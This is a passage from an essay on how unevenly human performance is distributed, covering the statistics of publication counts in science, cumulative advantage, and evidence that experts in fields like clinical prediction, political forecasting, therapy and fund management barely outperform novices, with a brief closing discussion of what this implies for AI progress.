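| Exponential tail | People add output steadily, but at different rates |
| Symmetric | Something evens out people's output |

The exponential-tail category was probably dominant in 75 percent of the samples. In a pure exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 people produces 10 times as much as the median person and the best of a million produces 20 times as much, compared with 22 and 707 times for a power law with α = 2. This suggests that the best performers are usually far ahead of the median, but not as far as a pure power law implies. The exponential-tail category also includes curves that follow a power law up to some level and then fall more steeply, so the best person may produce much more than 10 times as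 much as the median person.

The proposed causes are less convincing than the shapes. Shockley's hurdles can produce a log-normal distribution even if past success has no effect on later work. An exponential tail may come from selection or luck, without any steady differences in how fast people work. In a pure exponential distribution, the number of people in each band of equal width is a constant percentage of the number in the band before. Selection comes fairly close to this in the imaginary profession with a cut-off of 130, where the percentages are 46, 41, 37 and 33. Luck produces the same kind of tail in the number of whole terms politicians serve if they all have the same chance of re-election.

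### From the median to the best

The name of a distribution says little about the distance between the median and the best unless we also know how steep it is. Joo and colleagues give an example of 1,000 people in which the top tenth produce 99.5 percent of all output. That is a power law with α = 0.5. (They write the exponent as 1.5 because they define it by the height of the curve.)

O'Boyle and Aguinis found that a power law fit the points scored by 100 college basketball players in one season better than a normal curve did. The players averaged 615 points with a standard deviation of 75, or 12 percent of the mean. A power law with that spread has an α of about 9.3, and the best of 100 players would score only about 1.5 times as much as the median player. These were probably the season's leading scorers, so the best player's lead over an average college player would be larger.

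The choice of curve matters most when people extrapolate beyond their data. According to Daniel and Todd, the top 1 percent of successful bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author in that group. Suppose the author at the 99th percentile stays on the list exactly 25 times as long. A log-normal curve fitted to that author and the median predicts that the best of 10,000 authors would stay on about 170 times as long as the median, while a power law predicts about 1,100 times.

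For the best of a million authors, the figures are about 720 and 49,000. Even if the median author spent only one week on the list, the power law would imply that the best one spent more than 900 years there. A power law might describe most of these authors well, but it must stop fitting somewhere below the best of a million.

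## Why a few scientists produce so much of the output

The statistician Alfred Lotka noticed how unevenly scientists publish long before psychologists began arguing about bell curves. In 1926 he counted the papers of authors in chemistry and found a simple pattern, which Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, gives in its general form:

authors with n papers = authors with one paper / n^a

The exponent a is often close to 2. In that case, for every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to 1.645, so 1/1.645, or 61 percent, of authors publish a single paper. About 6 percent publish ten or more. Lotka's exponent for the chemists was 1.888, which implies that 57 percent published one paper.

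An exponent of 2 gives a very heavy tail. The theoretical average number of papers is infinite, so the average in practice depends on how many papers one person can write. Authors average 3.2 papers if the limit is 100 and 4.6 if it is 1,000. The whole increase comes from the 0.6 percent of authors who write more than 100.

Lotka's law doesn't explain why a few scientists publish so much. They might be many times more able than their colleagues. They might also have had a lucky start, a job at a rich university, or thirty students who list them as a coauthor. We can use publication counts to estimate how much people differ in research ability only if we know how much of the difference in output comes from these other causes.

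### Price's square-root law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, proposed that half of all papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the field's total number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, 10 would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, 100 would, which is only 1 percent of them.

This follows fairly closely from Lotka's law if the exponent is 2 and the most prolific author writes about 0.6 papers for every author in the field. In a field of 100 authors, the most prolific would write 61 papers, which is plausible. In a field of 10,000, the most prolific would write about 6,100, or three a week for 40 years. If nobody writes more than 500 papers, about 350 of the 10,000 authors produce half the output.

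Price's law also can't hold for groups of every size, as the blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out. If ten similar fields have 100 authors each, and ten authors in each field write half its papers, then 100 of the 1,000 authors write half of all the papers, not the 32 that the law predicts.

Scientific output is very concentrated, though usually less so than Price's law implies. Under that law, half of a field's papers come from a group whose size is the square root of the number of researchers. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* derives the distribution that the law implies and finds no empirical support for using it to model publication counts. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted articles in leading journals by 25,006 agricultural researchers. For the law to hold, 158 of them would have needed about 150 articles each in ten years, but only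 460 had as many as ten.

### Success that breeds success

In 1976, Price also suggested a cause, which is that each success makes the next one more likely. He found that Lotka's inverse-square pattern is a limiting case of the distribution this process produces. The process doesn't require any scientist to be better than another.

Suppose two equally able scientists have one paper each. Each new paper goes to one of them at random, with chances proportional to the number of papers they already have, until they have 100 between them. Every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is then equally likely, so about half the time one of them ends up with at least three times as many papers as the other. If a fair coin decided who got each new paper, a split that lopsided would almost never happen.

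In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton had already described how such feedback might work. The title refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar contributions. Credit brings money, students and time, which can lead to more papers.

In 1974, Paul Allison and John Stewart tested whether scientists' advantages accumulate by comparing American scientists at different career stages. If they do, publications should become more unequally distributed as a generation ages, and they were more unequal among the older scientists. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) quotes the underlying prediction that productive scientists will be "even more productive in the future".

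But the same pattern could arise without feedback from recognition. Some scientists lose interest in research as they get older, which adds people with very low output to the older groups. Differences in talent may also take years to show. And the older scientists in the comparison started their careers in a different era, so they may never have resembled the younger ones.

### Winning a grant by a hair

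A funding threshold provides a better test, because the people just above and just below it are nearly the same. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied Dutch grants for recent PhD graduates. Reviewers scored the proposals, and the highest-scoring ones won. Near the cut-off, small chance differences in scoring decided who received €250,000.

| Outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
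|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Later became full professor | 28% | 19% |

Over the following eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the original grant. Part of the gap arose because the winners applied more often. If the losers had applied as often and kept their own success rate of one application in four, about 15 percent of them would have won a mid-career grant, still well below the winners' 26 percent.

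Bol and colleagues found that a lucky grant led to more money and a better job, but they found no jump at the threshold in later papers, citations or h-index (the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each). The lack of a jump matters more for explaining the tail in publications. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British medical researchers who won an early grant later raised more income but had no other advantage in academic output, although women who won did gain citations.

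The funding advantage also seems smaller elsewhere. Across fourteen programmes run by six other funders in Europe and North America, 20 percent of narrow winners won later funding, compared with 18 percent of narrow losers. The winners' advantage there came mainly from applying more often, and reviewers didn't clearly favour them.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* considers whether failure might help people by teaching them something or making them work harder. Narrow losers who apply again tend to have better-cited papers than narrow winners who apply again. But weaker losers may be more likely to give up, in which case those who continued would look better even if failure did not help them.

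These studies are fairly strong evidence that winning funding makes scientists more likely to win it again, but fairly weak evidence that this is why a few scientists publish far more than the rest. They compare people near a threshold over about a decade, so they could miss an effect that builds more slowly, or one that is much larger among the few scientists who win the most.

### A personal factor times luck

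The main alternative is that some scientists are simply better, and stay better. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, developed a model of this from the careers of 2,887 physicists, along with data from other fields. They measured a paper's impact by its citations, and treated it as the product of two numbers:

impact = Q × luck

Each scientist has a Q that stays the same throughout their career. Luck is drawn anew for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everyone in the field. Both Q and luck follow a log-normal distribution.

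To estimate Q, you average the logarithms of the citations to all of a scientist's papers, subtract the average logarithm of luck, and undo the logarithm. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

Q = e^(average of ln c − μ)

where c is a paper's citations and μ is the same for everybody. In other words, Q is the geometric mean of the scientist's citation counts divided by a constant. A physicist whose five papers have 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 citations has a geometric mean of 20. A colleague with 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 has a geometric mean of 40, and therefore twice the Q.

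Taking logarithms stops one lucky hit from dominating the estimate, but Q is still uncertain for anyone with few papers. Suppose the logarithm of luck has a standard deviation of 1, so that a paper one standard deviation above average gets 2.7 times the typical number of citations. The standard error of the average is then about 0.32 for a scientist with ten papers and 0.1 for one with a hundred, which means errors in Q of roughly 37 percent and 11 percent.

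Q can therefore explain most of the variation between careers even if single papers depend mostly on luck. If the logarithm of Q has a standard deviation of 0.5 across scientists, Q accounts for a fifth of the variation between single papers but 93 percent of the variation between averages over 50 papers.

The evidence for a constant Q comes mostly from the timing of each scientist's best paper. Physicists tend to have their biggest hit fairly early, but they also publish most when they are young. Once Sinatra and colleagues allowed for this, they found that the best paper was equally likely to be anywhere in a scientist's sequence of papers, so the early hits are not evidence of decline with age. For a physicist with 50 papers, the chance that the best is among the first ten is 20 percent, the same as for the last ten.

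This counts against some forms of cumulative advantage. If growing fame or experience made each paper more successful than the one before, the best paper would usually come late. It doesn't count against an advantage that only lets people write more papers, since the best paper could still fall anywhere in a longer list. The Q model takes the number of papers as given, so it is much better at explaining who gets cited than why 6 percent of authors publish ten or more papers.

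It also doesn't show that Q is ability. A physicist who works on a fashionable topic at a famous university for forty years will have a high Q partly for those reasons. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and argues that a modified model of random citing could produce the same pattern. The original model failed because it gave no scientist a consistently high impact. Misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers, so a paper that happens to get a few early citations can collect many more, whatever its merits.

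Q may not be quite constant, either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's hits tend to come close together, so the model describes differences between people better than changes within one person's career. A hot streak that begins at a random time would explain the clustering while leaving the date of the best paper unpredictable. Even so, *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the model also fits careers outside science, and fits them better than pure chance does.

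Prolific scientists seem to produce more highly cited papers too, rather than padding their lists with weak ones. *Quantity and/or Quality?* found that researchers in agriculture and food science with one paper had 0.03 highly cited papers on average, while those with two had 0.08. In several larger fields, including the life sciences and psychology, the number of highly cited papers rose faster than the number of papers. Some prolific scientists probably have both a high Q and a high rate of work.

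### Staying at the top

Top producers stay at the top far more often than they would if they owed their position mainly to luck. Kwiek and Szymula sorted about 320,000 late-career scientists in 38 countries into ten productivity classes at each stage of their careers. About half of those in the top tenth at one stage were still there at the next, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Moves between the very bottom and the very top were rare, at 1 percent or less.

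Pure luck can't explain that much persistence. Lasting talent would keep a scientist at the top, but a lasting job at a rich laboratory might too. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024), a related study of Polish scientists, acknowledges that its data leave out nearly all features of the working environment, which it says strongly affect productivity. These results also describe a selected group, because following only late-career scientists leaves out everyone who quit early.

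*The European research elite* (2025) used surveys of academics in 11 countries to look for predictors of high output. Characteristics of the academics' institutions predicted little, which the paper takes as support for the "sacred spark", an old theory that some scientists have an inner drive that others lack. I would be wary of that interpretation, because academics who already publish a lot may come to describe themselves as driven.

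### Where scientists work

Professors at prestigious universities publish more, either because those universities hire better people or because they make people more productive. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate these explanations by studying the move from a PhD to a first faculty job among 2,453 computer scientists in the United States and Canada.

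In 359 pairs of researchers working at similarly prestigious departments, the one with the more prestigious doctorate did not publish more papers than the other, on average, in the first five years. In another 194 pairs with similar training and publication records, the one who got a job at a more prestigious department published an average of 5.1 more papers over the next five years.

However, the person at the better department came out ahead in only 57 percent of those pairs. Other differences between the two people, including luck, evidently mattered more than the department in any single pair.

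Way and colleagues also checked whether prestigious departments had hired people who already published more. People hired by departments ten places higher in the ranking had published, on average, only 0.28 more papers in the five years before hiring, which seems too little to explain the later gap. But students publish few papers, so a small gap among them could reflect a difference in ability that grows once they run their own projects. Hiring committees also read letters and interview candidates, so they may spot promise that doesn't show in publication records.

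Small differences in promise can lead to very different placements. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* explains this with a high hiring threshold. Suppose one university's graduates are on average 0.6 standard deviations better than another's, and employers hire only people at least three standard deviations above the weaker group's average. They would then hire about 0.8 percent of the stronger group and 0.13 percent of the weaker one, a sixfold difference.

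The main thing a prestigious department provides seems to be people. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022), Zhang, Wapman and colleagues studied 78,802 American professors in 25 disciplines. In some disciplines, such as chemistry, professors normally publish with the students and postdocs in their research group, while in others they mostly don't.

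Professors in disciplines with research groups published 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in other disciplines. Without the papers they wrote with group members, the figures were almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.78. The most prestigious tenth of institutions had 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth, and 8.2 times as many in biology. Group members published about the same number of papers each wherever they worked, so professors at elite institutions published more mostly because they had more group members.

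Labour is only part of the explanation. Each step up the ten levels of prestige added 0.06 papers a year with group members as co-authors and 0.04 without them. Better colleagues, lighter teaching or greater ability could all contribute to the papers without group members, which made up about 40 percent of the rise.

If the environment were decisive, established professors should publish more after moving to a better university. Zhang and colleagues found that those who moved to places with more funded labour built groups with 0.9 more members than those who moved to places with less. But *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) compared what 11,535 American professors published before and after moving, and found no lasting gain. Their output did rise, but it had been rising before they moved. It stayed within about 5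 percent of what each person's earlier trend predicted, even for moves to more prestigious places.

Their method may understate the benefit because it projects each person's earlier growth forward in a straight line, and few people can sustain that growth for long. As a check, they matched movers with similar colleagues who stayed and again found almost no difference, but that comparison combines upward and downward moves, so gains and losses could cancel out.

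The two sets of results are compatible if the environment matters most at the start. A new professor has no group, and a rich department helps them build one quickly. A professor who moves at 45 may already have a group, collaborators and a research programme. Yan and Ni accept that institutions may shape the formative years.

How many papers scientists publish and how often those papers are cited may also depend on different things. According to *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026), professors in the United States who trained abroad publish 1.13 more papers a year than others. Among people of the same rank and field at the same university in the same year, the gap is still 0.89, but their lead in papers among the most-cited 1 percent almost disappears. So highly cited papers are closely tied to where scientists work. Since moving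 up didn't raise citation impact in Yan and Ni's data, much of that link may exist because the best universities hire scientists who are already highly cited.

None of these gaps is large enough to produce the tail by itself. Zhang and colleagues estimate that professors at the most prestigious universities produce roughly twice as much as those at the least prestigious. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* compares researchers at elite and non-elite institutions and reports a gap of only 8.5 percent in papers over the first 15 years of a career, though 62 percent in citations. Under Lotka's law, the top 6 percent of authors have at least ten times as many papers as the typical author, who has one.

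### Thirty names on a paper

Publication counts usually give every author of a paper full credit for it, and papers have more authors than they used to. Single authors wrote nearly half of all science and engineering papers in 1955, but teams wrote 80 percent by 2000, according to *The Science of Collaboration*.

Giving every author full credit for a paper raises the counts of people who lead large groups the most, which lengthens the tail of the distribution. If a professor has ten students who each lead two papers a year and put the professor's name on both, the professor has 20 papers a year and each student has two. By this count the professor is ten times as productive as each student, although the group produces fewer than two papers per person.

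The usual remedy is fractional counting, which divides one unit of credit equally among a paper's authors. With two authors on each paper, the professor's total falls to ten and each student's to one, so the ratio is still ten to one, because the professor's name is on every student's papers. Fractional counting works better for comparing people in teams of different sizes. Someone with 20 five-author papers and someone with four solo papers have the same fractional total, though a full count gives the first person five times as many papers.

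Physics has the most extreme cases. Elephant in the Lab's *How many authors does it really need to write a paper?* describes a paper with 5,154 authors and about 1.1 words of text per author. Under full counting, each author gets credit for a whole paper, so this one counts as 5,154 publications. A physicist in such a collaboration can gain many papers a year by doing useful technical work, without writing any of them.

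Group leaders may still contribute by choosing the questions, raising money and rescuing failing projects, and a bad leader can waste the work of ten people. But counting authors' names on papers doesn't measure a skilled leader's contribution, which is the difference between what the group produces and what it would have produced under someone else.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Lasting talent, accumulating advantage and a permanent job at a rich university would all tend to keep the same people at the top, but they differ in how much that persistence should fade over time. If output depends on fixed differences in ability plus fresh luck in each five-year period, a scientist's output in the first period should predict output 20 years later about as well as it predicts output in the next period. A correlation of 0.6 between adjacent periods would then also be about 0.6 between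 the first and fifth. If output in each period instead directly affects only output in the next, the correlation between the first and fifth periods falls to 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Real careers probably combine the two processes, and a long enough record of the same people could help to estimate how much each contributes.

A more direct test would be to change a scientist's resources. If the most productive scientists publish more because they have more people working for them, professors who gain students for reasons unrelated to their talent should publish more, and those who lose students should publish less, but papers per group member should hardly change. If talent explains the difference, the best professors should still publish more than others who have groups of the same size and students of the same quality.

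Testing whether early advantages accumulate requires a lottery. A funder could award grants at random among equally rated young applicants, then track everyone's papers, including those of people who never apply again. If the gap between winners and losers kept widening after the grants ran out, it would be hard to explain by ability, because the lottery would have made the two groups equally able on average. The trial would cost the funder little, but it would have to run for decades, since prolific scientists build their lead over a whole career.

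## Professions in which experts barely outperform novices

In some professions, people with decades of experience do about as well as people who have just started, and sometimes worse than a short equation. If there are many such professions, a wide range of human performance isn't typical, even though a few scientists publish far more than their colleagues and a chess champion almost never loses to a beginner.

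### Clinicians against equations

The American psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to this issue in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods more formally in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks about the case, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction, so anyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer.

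In one study that Meehl reviewed, Theodore Sarbin asked university counsellors to predict the grades of 162 first-year students. The counsellors had interviewed the students and had access to their test results and school records. An equation using only each student's aptitude score and rank at school did at least as well.

Meehl found about twenty such studies, and none of them convincingly favoured the clinicians. Grove and Meehl later counted 136, on a wide range of predictions, and the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. In a 2000 meta-analysis of these studies by William Grove and four colleagues, the mechanical method was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. A second meta-analysis, Aegisdottir (2006), covered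 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a 13 percent advantage for statistical methods in its most rigorous sample.

These studies compare experts with equations, so they don't show that a novice relying on intuition would do as well as a clinician. But a clerk with no training in psychology can apply an equation, so a novice who has the right one can usually match an expert at these predictions. The averages may hide a few exceptional clinicians who would beat the equation.

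### Knowing much and predicting poorly

Experts predict surprisingly poorly given how much they know. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) opens with an imaginary fatal disease. An expensive drug can prolong patients' lives, and Congress wants to give it to those who would gain the most time, but only a few specialists can predict who they are.

In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each and then judged how severe the disease was overall. Their overall judgements didn't predict how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined their ratings of the separate features did, to some extent. The pathologists could see things in a biopsy that a novice couldn't, but they lost the benefit when they combined what they saw into an overall judgement.

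Hambrick (1998) notes that Camerer and Johnson's review covers predictions of complicated outcomes, such as an applicant's success at university, from a set of observable facts. Experts often look for unusual facts that would overturn the normal prediction. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema almost every Friday but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict this week better than an equation based on his past habits. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and each unnecessary correction makes their predictions worse.

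Grawitch defends the experts in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail*, on the grounds that many tests give them a fixed set of facts and require an immediate answer, whereas in real work they decide which questions to ask and what to find out next. This is a good objection to tests done entirely on paper, but it applies less to Sarbin's counsellors, who conducted their own interviews. The argument also fits Einhorn's result, since the equation was useless until a pathologist had examined the biopsy.

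### Political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts for almost twenty years and published the results in 2005. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining, keeping or losing strength at the next election, and participants divided ten points among them according to how likely they thought each one was (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*).

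Tetlock's 284 experts made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, their forecasts were about as accurate as treating the three possible outcomes of each question as equally likely, and less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists were no better in their own field than well-informed experts from other fields. Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts, so some knowledge helped, but knowing more than an attentive newspaper reader added very little.

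The result depends partly on how Tetlock scored the forecasts. A common method adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better:

- Someone who gives each outcome a probability of one-third always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67.
- An expert who gives one outcome 80 percent and the others 10 percent each scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong. If the expert is right half the time, the average is 0.76.

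This expert picks the correct outcome 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, but still gets a worse score. If the expert had been less confident, giving the favourite 50 percent and the others 25 percent each, the average score would have been 0.63. So experts can know considerably more than novices and still lose the whole advantage through overconfidence.

### Therapists and doctors over the years

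For *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre for an average of 4.7 years, and in one case for almost 18. Before every session, the therapists' 6,591 patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, so the hardest cases didn't just go to the experienced therapists.

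The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations. This improvement shrank by 0.012 for each year a therapist had worked at the centre. If the trend continued, a therapist whose patients improved by 0.94 at the start would see them improve by 0.82 after ten years. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that each extra year leads to about one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients. The decline remained after they adjusted for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment and the size of therapists' caseloads.

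The decline is too small to matter much, but the lack of improvement is notable. A 2022 replication by Germer and colleagues found largely no link between experience and outcomes, according to FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*. But in a survey of more than 4,000 therapists that Goldberg and colleagues cite, most felt they had developed professionally over their careers.

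As therapists at the counselling centre gained experience, their patients did become slightly less likely to leave after one or two sessions. This could have made the therapists' later results look worse if the additional patients who stayed were harder to help. Goldberg and colleagues checked for this and still found a decline.

The evidence on doctors is mixed. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32, performance got worse with experience on every measure, and in 13 more it got worse on some measures. Only two found any improvement without a later decline. One of the strongest studies covered 39,007 heart-attack patients and 4,546 doctors, and found that mortality rose by 0.5 percent for every year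 since the doctor had left medical school. That would mean about 10 percent more deaths after twenty years, but the standard error on the yearly figure was 0.27 percent, so chance could just about explain the result.

*Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), a later review of 63 evaluations published between 2004 and 2020, found quite different results. Performance was better with experience on at least some measures in 27 evaluations, worse in 14, and unrelated in 22. Experienced doctors were safer, particularly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 studies of 7.3 million patients and found that older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, but in the few studies of non-surgical care, younger doctors' patients did. All of these studies were observational, and most had at least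 a moderate risk of bias.

Counting studies also doesn't measure how much better or worse the doctors were. Most of the studies compared different doctors at one time, so they can't separate the effect of experience from other differences between older and younger doctors. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points out that an older doctor may have a weaker memory, a more specialised practice and a medical education from before the current standards existed. In Choudhry and colleagues' review, younger doctors did better in all 12 studies that tested knowledge, but many of those studies asked about recent topics such as HIV or new heart-attack treatments. A doctor could get better at treating patients every year and still score worse than a recent graduate on such a test.

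### Beating the market

Fund managers invest other people's money, so their results are public and easy to measure. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied American funds from 1984 to 2006. They measured alpha, a fund's return minus the return on a comparable mix of investments that requires no stock picking. Together, these funds had an alpha of about zero before fees and between −0.8 and −1.0 percent a year after fees. An investor who knew nothing about companies and bought a cheap fund that tracks the whole market would have done better than the average professional's clients.

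Professional investors can be skilled and still fail to beat the market on average. Investors as a group own the whole market, so if those who track it earn the market return, the active ones must also earn that return on average, before costs. Anyone who beats the market does so at another investor's expense. If every active investor became twice as good at analysing companies, their average return before costs would still match the market's. A novice who buys a tracking fund also benefits from this analysis, because it helps set the prices of the shares in the fund.

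To see whether individual managers differ, Fama and French simulated 10,000 histories in which every fund had a true alpha of zero, and compared them with actual returns. There were more very good and very bad funds than luck alone would produce. The results fit a normal distribution of true alpha before fees, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. About one fund in six would then beat the market by more than 1.25 percent a year, and one in 44 by more than 2.5 percent. Fama and French don't think this is much skill, but the average fund held $648 million, so an extra 1.25 percent is worth about $8 million a year.

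It is very hard to tell which managers have this skill. Suppose luck gives a fund's yearly returns a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A manager with a true alpha of 1.25 percent would need 64 years of results before their average was two standard errors above zero. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expect a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3 percent of active funds.

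Other economists believe fund managers are more skilled. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found a flaw in the simulations. The simulations redrew months at random, so a fund with a short history could end up with only a few, and an average over so few months can easily look extreme. This overstated how much luck could explain. An earlier method erred in the other direction, finding skill in simulated data that contained none. After correcting the flaw, Harvey and Liu found more evidence of skill than the simulations had, but less than the earlier method had.

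*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) measures skill in dollars instead of percentages. A manager who beats the market by 2 percent with $100 million gains $2 million, as does one who beats it by 0.2 percent with $1 billion, although the first manager's margin is ten times as large. By this measure, the average fund gained $3.2 million a year from the market, and large differences between funds lasted for up to ten years.

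### When practice produces expertise

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they were studying different jobs. Those who studied chess masters, weather forecasters or livestock judges found real expertise, while those who studied clinical psychologists, parole officers or stockbrokers found little. Doctors and nurses fell in between. The jobs in which researchers found expertise mostly involve physical things or fixed rules, with recurring problems and quick feedback. Those in which they found little require predicting human behaviour, usually with little or no feedback.

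Daniel Kahneman, a leading sceptic about experts, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, reached a similar conclusion together in 2009. They named two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues predict what will happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is not a sign that either condition holds. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus between the two camps since the 1990s.

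Chess meets both conditions. The same position always has the same best move, and a player who leaves a queen undefended usually finds out on the next turn. In stock picking, the cues change as soon as enough people notice them, because buyers push up the price of any share that looks cheap. Feedback comes after months or years and is mostly noise. If it takes 64 years to tell whether a manager is good, the manager can't learn much from one year's returns.

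People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

The two conditions may also explain why experience seems to help surgeons more than other doctors, since a surgeon sees bleeding immediately and a physician may never learn how a patient fared. They explain the therapists' results less well. Therapists at the counselling centre could look up their patients' scores before each session but still didn't improve. A score can show that a patient is getting worse without showing what the therapist should have done differently. In another 2016 study, at an agency with a clearer system of feedback, there was some evidence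 that therapists can improve with experience.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People use the evidence from these professions to support three different claims:

1. Experience does not make people better at the job.
2. Experts do no better than novices.
3. Individuals do not differ in how well they do the job.

The first claim is about change in the same person, so the best test is to follow people over time, as Goldberg and colleagues did. It can be true even if experts are far better than novices. Most drivers, for example, stop improving noticeably after a few years but are still much better than someone who has never driven.

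Testing the second claim requires a comparison with untrained people, and few studies make one. The reviews of doctors include no comparison between physicians and untrained adults, who would presumably do very badly. The trainee therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' study were graduate students or recent graduates with one to three hours of supervision a week. These results show a narrow range of performance among people already admitted to a profession, as we would expect from range restriction.

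The third claim matters most for the human range, and it can be false when the first is true. Among the therapists, about 1 percent of the variation in patients' improvement came from differences between therapists. The percentage is small because it is a share of the variation among individual patients, who differ enormously in how much they improve with any therapist. Goldberg and colleagues' figures imply that therapists' true averages have a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If these averages are normally distributed, patients of a therapist at the 99th percentile would improve by about 1.19 and patients of one at the 1st percentile by about 0.69, a ratio of 1.7.

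The therapists' own contributions probably differ by a larger ratio, because some patients would have recovered anyway. If half of the average improvement would have happened without therapy, the better therapist adds 0.72 and the worse one adds 0.22, a ratio of more than three to one. Nobody knows the actual share for these patients, since there was no untreated group.

Such differences are hard to see in practice. The typical therapist in the study had 19 patients, and averages over 19 patients would vary by luck alone with a standard deviation of 0.25, more than twice the real spread among therapists. For the same reason, the finding that 39 percent of the therapists got better over time is weak evidence that any particular one did. If no therapist's ability changed, about half would still seem to improve by chance.

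Political forecasting is a clearer case. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with thousands of volunteers. After each year they put the most accurate 2 percent into teams and called them superforecasters. About 70 percent of superforecasters were still in the top 2 percent a year later, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*. If accuracy were pure luck, only about 2 percent would have been, though some of the persistence may have come from working with other good forecasters.

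Most superforecasters weren't professionals in the subjects they forecast. So forecasting skill varies widely and persistently between people, even though a career in politics or economics does little to produce it. Comparing experts with novices would not have revealed these differences, because the two groups overlap so much.

### What a small gap means for AI

If experts are only slightly better than novices, AI may need little improvement to go from novice to expert level. Clinical prediction is the best example. In the 1940s, an equation that someone could work out by hand was already as accurate as the average clinician, so getting through most of the range of human performance took no intelligence.

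Experts and novices may instead be close together because nobody can do much better. Suppose some elections are so uncertain that even a perfect forecaster would pick the winner only 70 percent of the time. If novices are right 60 percent of the time and experts 65, AI can pass the experts easily but then gain at most another 5 points. If the outcomes are predictable and people just lack the information or patience to predict them, AI might reach 95 percent. The human scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true, but results from AI systems in forecasting tournaments can help.

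Some fields do seem to have a low ceiling, at least with the information now available. Large's *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients* found that patients in high-risk categories had 4.84 times the odds of suicide of other patients, and that the results had not improved over time. If 1 percent of the lower-risk patients died by suicide, more than 95 percent of the high-risk warnings would be wrong. In the stock market, the ceiling comes from competition. The first AI system to analyse companies better than everyone else could make a great deal of money, but once many investors had equally good systems, their average alpha before costs would return to zero.

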